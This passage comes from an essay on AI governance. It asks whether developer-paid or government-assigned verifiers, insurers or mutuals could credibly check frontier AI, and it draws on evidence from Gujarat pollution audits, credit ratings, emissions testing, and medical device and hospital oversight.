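It still doesn't work perfectly. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy whoever is doing best. Sometimes the companies drifted into behaving safely whatever the regulator did. A bad regulator then kept the whole 1.2 units while a good one netted 0.2, so regulators grew complacent and unsafe behavior returned.

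The paper also compares this market with a government regulator that detects unsafe companies equally well. The government regulator prevents more recklessness, and eliminates it in the dilemma zone. But it does worse overall because it also punishes companies when the risk is low and society would prefer speed. Private regulators stop investing in many of those cases, since they can't deter the companies and the government won't pay them.

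The market's main advantage over a government regulator is therefore that it overregulates less. In the paper's model, overregulation stops being an important concern once harm to outsiders is large, for instance 20% of the benefit of having new AI capabilities early. Someone who expects catastrophic harm to outsiders should therefore give this advantage little weight. Private regulators could still be preferable if they were better at detecting danger, but the model can't be used to test this because it assumes that both kinds of regulator detect danger equally well.

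Some of the model fits frontier AI fairly well. Developers race, and they can probably tell a demanding evaluator from an undemanding one. But the model has fifty companies copying one another, while the industry has only a handful of leaders, a mismatch the paper partly acknowledges. A more serious problem is that the model matches companies with regulators, so companies can't choose a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect that real companies would pay more for favorable evaluators, and they don't model capture. They suggest that many regulators would be harder to capture than one. That seems right if a company has to win over most of them, but a company that chooses its own regulator has to win over only that one.

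The vigilant incentive also depends on the government discovering every miss. In a modified model where the government discovers only a fraction *q* of misses, a bad regulator usually keeps its payment, and the payment must exceed 1/*q* units for investing to be worthwhile. That is about 3.3 units if the government finds 30% of misses and 20 units if it finds 5%. A government would need considerable expertise to find many misses, but it delegated regulation in the first place because it lacked expertise.

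The Great American AI Act draft would let the federal Center revoke a verifier's license. Revocation would work rather like taking back a vigilant payment and would have the same problem.

### What honesty costs a verifier

Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If the verifier fails the developer's model, there is a 60% chance that the developer will leave. Honestly failing the model would then cost the verifier an expected $6 million in fees (60% of $10 million, ignoring interest). These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any scheme in which the company chooses its verifier.

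A penalty for false passes can outweigh the $6 million if some of them are discovered. If 5% are discovered, the penalty must exceed $120 million, because 5% of $120 million is $6 million. That is 60 years of fees from this client, and a small verifier would go bankrupt before paying it all. If 30% are discovered, a penalty above $20 million is enough.

Taking away the verifier's license might work better than a fine. A verifier with ten such clients would lose $100 million in expected fees. At a 5% exposure rate, the expected loss is $5 million, still not quite enough to deter a false pass. At 30%, it is $30 million, which is easily enough. Governments that want honest verifiers should probably worry more about the exposure rate than the size of the fine. They could raise the exposure rate by repeating a sample of the tests, for example.

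For the worst AI risks, the exposure rate may well be low. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might pass its assessment and then never have a user who wants to make one.

The example also shows how competition can backfire, because each additional licensed verifier makes it easier for a developer to switch to a lenient one. Competition might still produce better or faster tests, as Hadfield and Clark hope, but only if the developers paying for them want better tests.

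Concern for reputation may keep certifiers accurate when they test toasters but fail to do so for AI, as Weil (2026) explains in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical products, and consumers care about the result because faulty products would hurt them. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who aren't customers, so the market gives verifiers less reason to be strict. *Intermediaries Revisited* (Barnett, 2011) examines the general assumption, which people often make, that certifiers profit from being accurate.

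### Assigned verifiers and pooled fees

If the government assigns the verifier, the developer can't switch to another, which removes the $6 million cost. Even a modest expected penalty should then make an honest report the better choice.

Pooling fees doesn't by itself remove a verifier's incentive to pass its clients. Suppose every developer pays into a common fund, which pays whichever verifier a developer selects. A verifier that gives a developer a failing result still loses $2 million a year in fees if that developer then selects someone else. The pool helps only if the verifier's income no longer depends on being chosen. Anthropic's framework suggests pooled funding but lets the developer choose the verifier, so it would need some further protection.

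Assigning verifiers to developers also has weaknesses. A verifier with guaranteed work has no reason to flatter the developer, but it has little reason to work hard. If a thorough assessment costs $500,000 more than a superficial one and poor work is discovered 5% of the time, the penalty for poor work must exceed $10 million to make thoroughness worthwhile. Assigned inspectors may also be lenient because they hope for a job at the developer. Whoever makes the assignments must know which verifiers are competent and resist lobbying over who gets which company.

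Economists have evidence on how much payment and choice matter, including an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, and studies of credit ratings.

### Making an insurer the verifier

Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, so that the verifier would lose its own money if it were too lenient. The insurer would assess a developer's safety, set a premium, and pay claims if the developer's systems hurt people. It could hire the same experts as an IVO and refuse to renew coverage until the developer fixed a problem.

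UL began this way in 1894, when fire insurers backed a laboratory to assess the dangers of electricity. Weil also points to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which auto insurers fund to rate cars on measures such as how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Insurers want accurate ratings because they pay for the accidents.

Weil argues that the government wouldn't need AI expertise because it would only set the minimum coverage and check that insurers follow ordinary solvency and conduct rules, but these tasks do require some knowledge of AI. To choose a sensible minimum, officials have to estimate how much damage an AI system could do. To check an insurer's solvency, they have to judge whether its reserves match the risks it has taken on. Both are probably easier than evaluating a model directly.

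Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews when insurers' safety efforts outweigh moral hazard and finds a mixed record. Insurance seems to have reduced some catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it had little benefit or made things worse for small and frequent pollution.

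A liability insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by helping its client avoid blame for them. Trout calls the second approach the most severe failure of regulation by insurance. In cyber insurance, for instance, critics have found insurers hiring lawyers who hide damaging information. Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, would give insurers less to gain from this.

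Trout expects little from an insurance mandate that covers many companies and minor harms with policies of about $100 million, because insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could and the largest companies would use captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent. Trout prefers a mandate that applies to a few frontier developers, covers named catastrophes for $2 billion or more, and bars captives.

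It isn't clear who would sell such a policy. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of coverage for annual premiums of roughly 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for ordinary cyber insurance. Trout expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million.

Insurers have recently been moving away from covering AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the underlying problem is that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify such things.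 An insurer may therefore need a competent AI verifier before it can verify AI systems itself.

Demand for AI insurance is also uncertain. Liability rules drive demand for insurance in many industries (*Insuring emerging risks*, 2025). The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which could persuade more developers to buy coverage. Eastland expects conflicts over who will pay (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

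### A mutual insurer owned by the labs

If commercial insurers won't cover frontier developers, the developers could insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurance company that its policyholders own. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a financial interest in a market for AI insurance.

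Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) credits it with encouraging brick houses and spreading fire-prevention practices. A brick house also protects the house next door. Its owner has little reason to pay for that protection, but an insurer covering the whole street has a reason, because it pays for fire damage to either house.

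Frontier developers could be in a similar position. If one company's AI system caused a disaster, the others would share the insured loss and probably the public backlash. Trout notes that nearly all the prominent examples of insurers acting as effective regulators are mutuals. Members know the technology, and each has a financial reason to object when another is careless. Developers could also lend engineers to the mutual, as the nuclear industry does.

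But a mutual owned by the developers is also a self-regulatory organization, so the lesson of DeMarzo and colleagues applies. It would have an incentive to reduce the losses its members pay for, and less incentive to reduce other losses. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company's care against normal practice in its industry. Trout concedes that an insurer covering the whole industry could therefore reduce claims by keeping that standard low. Members might also hesitate to disclose a serious incident to their closest competitors.

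Developers may not want a mutual. Frontier labs are poor insurance customers, according to *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, because most are large enough to do without outside insurance and they know much more about their risks than an insurer does. Trout would therefore combine a mandate with a threat that, if developers didn't form a mutual, the government would make commercial insurers create a joint pool with higher premiums. This would give developers a reason to cooperate only if they believed the government would carry out the threat.

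### Can insurers price a rare catastrophe?

Insurers have sometimes done better than governments at estimating rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from premiums for American nuclear plants that insurers expected serious core damage about once every 400 reactor-years. The leading government-commissioned estimate was once every 20,000 reactor-years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. Nuclear insurers also use inspection ratings to adjust premiums for individual plants.

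Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of coverage for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. In the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers had modeled pandemics and coped fairly well, but insurers covering business interruptions took heavy losses, partly because courts rejected exclusions that they had thought would protect them.

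Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have identified, even with little data, but fail badly with dangers they haven't imagined. AI-assisted pandemics and attacks on power grids are among the identified dangers. But AI changes quickly, so last year's estimate may be a poor guide to the risks of this year's models. An insurer that underprices a rare disaster can also look successful for years and take business from more careful competitors.

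The nuclear record also offers only limited reassurance. Policy limits protect nuclear insurers from the largest losses, so the insurers priced only the part of the risk they had agreed to cover. After inflation, their maximum coverage has barely grown since 1957.

The policy limit greatly weakens the insurer's incentive to demand precautions when the potential damage is much larger than the limit. If a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its policy pays at most $2 billion, the expected damage is $1 billion a year but the insurer's expected payout is only $2 million. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year and save the insurer $1 million. Even an insurer that knew the exact probability would have little financial reason to demand a precaution costing more than $1 million a year.

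Weil accepts much of this. For extreme catastrophes, the insurer would have no more to lose than a paid auditor, and no private fund could cover something like COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Weil replies that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as stronger containment and security against model theft, also make catastrophes less likely. That is probably true of those precautions, but it gives an insurer no reason to pay for one that helps only against catastrophes, such as a costly test of a model's ability to design pathogens.

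Several proposals would put more money at risk. An essay in Lawfare suggests making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. Either would raise the $2 billion in the example, but a bond would have to define the disaster in advance, and neither could cover the worst outcomes in full. Weil would keep public oversight for the risks that premiums don't reflect and require insurers to disclose their assessments and bear liability for false ones.

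## Experiments and statistical studies on who pays the inspector

Theory predicts that inspectors will go easy on companies that choose and pay them, but not how large the effect will be. Economists have measured it in pollution audits, bond ratings and car emissions tests. The best evidence comes from factories in western India, because researchers there assigned auditors at random and then checked their work.

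### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, many of the more polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certification for false reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

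Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a new audit system at 473 plants. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants used the new system and the other 240 stayed under the old one. The researchers randomly assigned each plant in the new system an auditor, which it had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, for the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the least accurate quarter of auditors getting 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half getting 52,500.

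Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old scheme, whose auditors did not expect the checks. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The discrepancy was especially large for airborne particulates. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors also placed 73% of their particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

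The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to around 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both schemes at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the reformed scheme. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visit, plants in the reformed scheme polluted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than plants under the old scheme. A few extremely dirty plants under the old scheme account for part of that difference, and limiting their influence reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and at the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

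The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. When a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. More accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly at plants that had reason to fear these penalties.

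### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks, because each plant in the reformed scheme got all three at once. When the accuracy bonus began a year later, the pollution levels that auditors reported in the reformed scheme rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. That is decent evidence that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. The bonus can't explain the whole difference between the schemes, since auditors in the reformed scheme had reported higher pollution from the start.

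Weaker evidence suggests that re-checks mattered. Auditors who had recently had a client re-measured became more accurate at plants under the old scheme, presumably because they realized those plants could be re-measured too.

No similar evidence isolates the effect of central payment. Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would do much alone, because plants that could still choose their auditors would look for lenient ones. Anyone who cites the Gujarat experiment to support pooled fees for AI verifiers should therefore also call for assigning the verifiers and re-checking their work.

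Gujarat later changed its audit scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national audit rules of 2025 don't mention the conflict of interest that depends on who pays the auditor. But they allow auditors to be assigned at random, which Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* describes as an acknowledgement of the Gujarat evidence.

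The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors they were checking over a longer period. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution.

### Bond ratings

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Nobody has assigned agencies to borrowers at random, but two changes in the industry allow useful comparisons.

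Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before it switched and no different afterwards. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category, and it reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain the increase, since Moody's was rating the same bonds. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

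A higher rating can still be just as accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that after agencies started charging issuers, they became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them sooner. The proposed explanation is that issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired. If so, S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned something reassuring. This is a point in favor of client-pays, and it might apply to AI developers, who have plenty of private information to share. Gujarat is a firmer test of honesty because the colleges measured the pollution themselves.

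The other change was the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In a typical industry, its share of corporate bond ratings grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but the growth was faster in some industries than others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to study how S&P and Moody's responded. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating from S&P or Moody's that was one step better, such as A instead of A−. The estimate fell to one in nine when they controlled for each company's finances and lasting characteristics.

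Ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment-grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. If competition caused the difference, it made ratings much less useful to the people relying on them.

Researchers dispute whether competition was the cause. Becker and Milbourn tested several other explanations, such as Fitch growing fastest where defaults were hard to predict, and found little support for them. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the link because Fitch's market share might depend on something that also affects ratings. Evidence on government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that S&P and Moody's gave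 higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another competitor, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

Charging investors instead of issuers wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those bonds but face rules that make it costly to hold anything with a low rating. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". The AI equivalent would be a business that wants to use a powerful model but needs a certificate before its lawyers will allow it.

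### Issuer-paid ratings in the 2008 crisis

People who compare AI verifiers to credit rating agencies usually have the 2008 crisis in mind. Before the crisis, agencies gave high ratings to mortgage-backed securities, many of which then failed. The agencies had been charging the issuers whose securities they rated since the early 1970s, so this practice alone can't explain why ratings failed so badly then.

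Issuers had more control over who rated mortgage securities than over who rated corporate bonds. S&P and Moody's rate nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, and can do so from public accounts, so an issuer gains little by refusing to hire them. Agencies couldn't rate mortgage securities without information from the issuer, so an issuer that expected a bad rating could withhold the information and hire another agency. The agencies also had much more money to gain from mortgage securities. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, and much of the industry's growth came from securities of this kind. Moody's employees later testified that the company had encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share.

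Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency in which the team that monitored securities after they were sold judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with issuers. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that the agency had the expertise to judge securities more accurately but that commercial pressure kept it from doing so.

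The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model by pointing out that even among mortgage securities, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the following ten years. But agencies can rank securities correctly and still rate them all too highly. That matters because many investors and regulators use fixed cutoffs, such as a rule that a pension fund may hold only investment-grade bonds. A safety certificate for AI would also be a cutoff, so a verifier could correctly rank five models from safest to most dangerous and still do harm by passing all five.

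Pre-release testing of AI looks more like rating mortgage securities than rating corporate bonds. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but a verifier needs the developer's cooperation to examine one that is unreleased or used only within the company.

### Emissions tests and local competition

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete for customers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations from 2007 to 2010. It compared pass rates at stations with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, controlling for the model, age and mileage of the cars.

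Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Stations failed only 7% of cars, so about one failure in a hundred became a pass. The first competitor had roughly three times that effect. These figures measure only the leniency that extra competition adds. Earlier studies of an older kind of test estimated that stations in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

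Several other results point to cheating, rather than to cars being in better condition near busy clusters of garages. Competition had no such effect at stations that test only their own organization's vehicles and can't lose customers. It also had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Failing a test made ordinary drivers 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

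The most convincing result comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored error codes just before the test, but this also leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. The test allowed two incomplete self-checks for cars from 2000 or earlier but only one for newer cars, so the trick was easier with the older cars. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones, which shows that inspectors gave in to commercial pressure where the test made it easy.

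New York's regulator audited every station at least once in 2010, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. The threat of losing a license, which verifiers would also face under the Great American AI Act draft, evidently didn't eliminate leniency. New stations also responded to competition more strongly than established ones, which is worrying for AI because nearly every verifier would be new to the market.

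In *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, Habte and Holm (2017) studied 22.5 million Swedish roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015 and also found that stations in more competitive areas were more lenient. Sweden had designed its market to discourage this, as they explain in a later version of the study.

### Does reputation keep inspectors honest?

The standard reply to this evidence is that inspectors need to be trusted to sell their services. Rating agencies have long made this argument about themselves. In 1995 a former Moody's executive called the agency's track record its "bread and butter".

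The studies give some support to the argument that reputation keeps inspectors honest. Becker and Milbourn cite earlier research which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002. Even in Gujarat, there is some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But enough customers wanted something other than accuracy that 29% of readings were still false.

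Reputation works better when customers soon learn whether the inspector was right. Bonds seldom default, and when they do, it may be years after the rating. Stock analysts make short-term forecasts, and their income comes indirectly from the investors who use those forecasts, not from the companies they analyze. Becker and Milbourn note that competition seems to make analysts more accurate. They think it had the opposite effect on rating agencies because it reduced the future profits an agency could expect from protecting its reputation.

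A garage near several competitors benefits if drivers know it as a place where cars pass. An inspector's paying customers often want a pass, so competition between inspectors leads to more passes. Competition doesn't harm honesty in general, though. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) found that ordinary companies under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries.

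An AI developer might want a strict verifier if the certificate had to persuade a skeptical bank or a court, but it would have less reason to want one if it only needed a pass to release a model. Concern for their reputation should also make verifiers more careful about faults that users quickly discover, such as safeguards that are easy to bypass, than about rare catastrophic dangers.

Limiting the number of verifiers could help each one earn enough to care about its reputation. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but add that in the United States even very concentrated markets haven't kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

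### How far the results carry over to AI

The most important difference between smoke and AI is that inspections of AI are harder to check. A second laboratory can sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the result with the legal limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic meter to see whether the plant passes. A second team of AI evaluators could rerun an automated test to check whether the verifier reported the score honestly, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the tests were difficult enough or whether the model would behave the same way in ordinary use.

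I would also expect leniency to appear in those judgments. Gujarat's auditors often made up numbers, which is easy to prove by taking a second reading. An AI verifier that wanted to please a developer could do so without inventing anything, by choosing an easier test, stopping its search sooner, or describing a troubling result as inconclusive. Re-checks would therefore probably do less for AI than they did in Gujarat, though a government that repeated some assessments from scratch might catch the worst cases.

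The number of potential clients also matters. A New York garage that fails a driver's car risks losing perhaps $1,000 a year in repair profits, and that was enough to influence inspection results. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and a verifier with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Unless the verifier has other income, its incentive to be lenient should be much stronger than in any of these studies. A nonprofit whose staff joined because they worry about AI might resist the pressure better than a garage, but none of the studies tested such inspectors.

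Random assignment would also be harder with so few companies. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, so a plant couldn't easily guess or influence which auditor it would get. With six developers and perhaps as many qualified verifiers, developers and verifiers would soon know each other well. Changing verifiers often would limit this, but a new verifier needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in complex settings for this reason. But long relationships may make verifiers more lenient. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer ties to a rating agency had better ratings but did not default less often.

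Honest reports may also change little if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Under the White House accord, a developer would face no penalty for a very negative audit. Even an independent auditor might therefore have less effect on a developer than the Gujarat auditors had on a textile mill.

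## Private and public regulators compared on the same job

Private and public bodies already do similar work in medicine, finance and electricity, so researchers can check whether the private ones are faster and how good their results are.

### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

A company that wants to sell a new heart valve in Europe chooses and pays a notified body, a private organization that a national government has authorized to check products against EU law. In the United States, the company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency.

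New medical devices have often reached Europe first. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined ten heart and blood-vessel treatments that used 27 newly authorized devices. European authorization came three to seven years before American authorization, and only 7 of the devices had FDA approval.

Slow reviewing probably explains only part of that gap, because the two systems asked for different evidence. A device could go on sale in the EU if it performed "as intended" and was likely to be safe, according to Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016). The FDA also wanted evidence that a high-risk device helped patients. A company might satisfy a notified body by showing that its new stent held an artery open, but the FDA might want a trial of whether patients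 had fewer heart attacks. Such a trial takes years whether the regulator is private or public.

Devices approved first in the EU also had more safety problems. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) followed 309 heart, bone and nerve devices that entered the EU market between 2005 and 2010. Authorities or manufacturers later issued a safety alert or recall for 27% of the devices approved first in the EU, compared with 14% of those approved first in the US. After adjusting for the type of device, the size of the company and several other differences, they estimated that EU-first devices had 2.9 times the risk of an alert or recall.

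That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.2, because only 11 of the US-first devices had an alert or recall. The EU-first group also includes 103 devices that did not get US approval during the study, perhaps in some cases because the manufacturer expected the FDA to refuse. More importantly, the study can't separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of the law. The FDA might have let the same devices through if it had applied the European test. Earlier evidence was even more limited. The 2012 review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* found just one direct comparison of EU and US recalls, by a consulting firm that the device industry's trade association had paid.

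Earlier approval may also have helped European patients less than the approval dates suggest. A member of Hwang's team told TCTMD (*Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*) that European doctors seem to wait for the results of American trials before recommending a device. If so, Europe was partly relying on evidence that US regulators required under their slower system.

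The best-known failure of a notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for about nine years. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, checked PIP's paperwork and quality system but not the implants themselves. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. French government inspectors also missed the fraud for years. They discovered it in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. In 2000, an FDA inspector had visited the factory and found serious faults in how it made a different, saline-filled implant, which PIP then stopped selling in the United States.

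From May 2021, a new EU law required more clinical evidence and stricter supervision of notified bodies. These bodies were still private, and manufacturers still chose and paid them, but they could no longer keep up with demand for certificates. In 2023 the EU gave makers of many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new ones, largely because the notified bodies lacked the capacity to issue them in time. Much of Europe's earlier speed therefore probably came from its lower legal requirements.

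### The FDA's outside reviewers

The FDA also uses private reviewers, who apply the same legal standard as its own staff. A 1997 law lets makers of some lower- and medium-risk devices pay an accredited outside organization to review their application. The application, called a 510(k), must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The organization recommends a decision, and the FDA then has 30 days to make the final one, not counting time spent waiting for more information.

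The FDA's third-party review hasn't been especially fast. According to the FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*, the whole process took an average of 158 days in fiscal year 2023, 149 in 2024 and 141 in 2025. A few very slow cases raise these averages, but the median was still between 109 and 126 days.

Most of that time passed before the FDA saw the application. In 2025, for example, the outside organization's first review averaged 74 days, including the time the manufacturer took to fix problems. The FDA's review averaged 41 days, and answering its questions took another 27.

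For applications that go straight to the FDA, the agency and the industry had agreed on a target average of 128 days for 2023, falling to 112 for 2025. The comparison is rough because these are targets rather than the FDA's actual times. But outside reviewers took longer than the target even though they are allowed to handle only certain kinds of device, generally not the hardest ones.

The program also gives some idea of how well private reviewers do the job. They recommended clearance for all 233 applications that reached a final outcome between October 2022 and March 2026. Manufacturers could fix or abandon a weak application before the recommendation, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers were lenient. But about one in eight of those applications wasn't cleared. The FDA refused 9, and another 21 ended without a decision, mostly because the manufacturer withdrew them.

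The FDA used to repeat much of the outside reviewers' work, which cancelled most of the time they might have saved. In 2017 it set a goal of ending routine re-reviews. It now makes about one request for more information for every four applications. The agency can probably rely on this lighter check because the devices resemble ones already on the market. An AI regulator would have less reason to rely on a light second check of a model with abilities that no earlier model had.

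### Hospital inspections

American hospitals allow a closer comparison, because private and public inspectors check them against much the same federal requirements. A hospital must meet these requirements to be paid by Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. It can ask state inspectors to check, or pay a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the program. About three-quarters of hospitals pay an accreditor, and the Joint Commission has more than 80% of that market.

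Patients seem to do about equally well whether a private or a public regulator inspects their hospital. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) covered 4.2 million hospital stays by patients aged 65 and over.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
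| Deaths within 30 days, 6 types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. The state-inspected hospitals are smaller and more often rural, and many have no intensive care unit. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, location and patients' illnesses, but such adjustments are never perfect. The study is good evidence against a large advantage for either kind of inspector, though not against a small one.

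Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, objected that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. By Pellegrini's count, 135 of 170 published studies favored accreditation or certification. A later review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes; 15 reported a benefit and 5 reported none. These results support accreditation, but several of the studies compare hospitals that follow an accreditor's standards closely with hospitals that don't, so they provide little evidence about whether a private inspector is better than a public one.

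Accreditors look much worse in the government's re-checks. CMS used to send state inspectors to a sample of facilities within 60 days of an accreditor's visit, without telling them what the accreditor had found. In fiscal year 2019, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress* (2025), state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 48 of the 99 general hospitals they visited, and the accreditor had missed at least one at 42 of those 48. When surgery centers, hospices and other facilities are included, accreditors missed at least one serious deficiency at 93 of the 107 facilities where state inspectors found any.

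The 42 out of 48 figure exaggerates the problem somewhat. An accreditor that finds three of four serious deficiencies still counts as having missed one, and some deficiencies may have appeared after its visit. Many of the failures involved building safety, such as fire protection, rather than medical care. The measure also excludes anything the accreditor found and the state missed.

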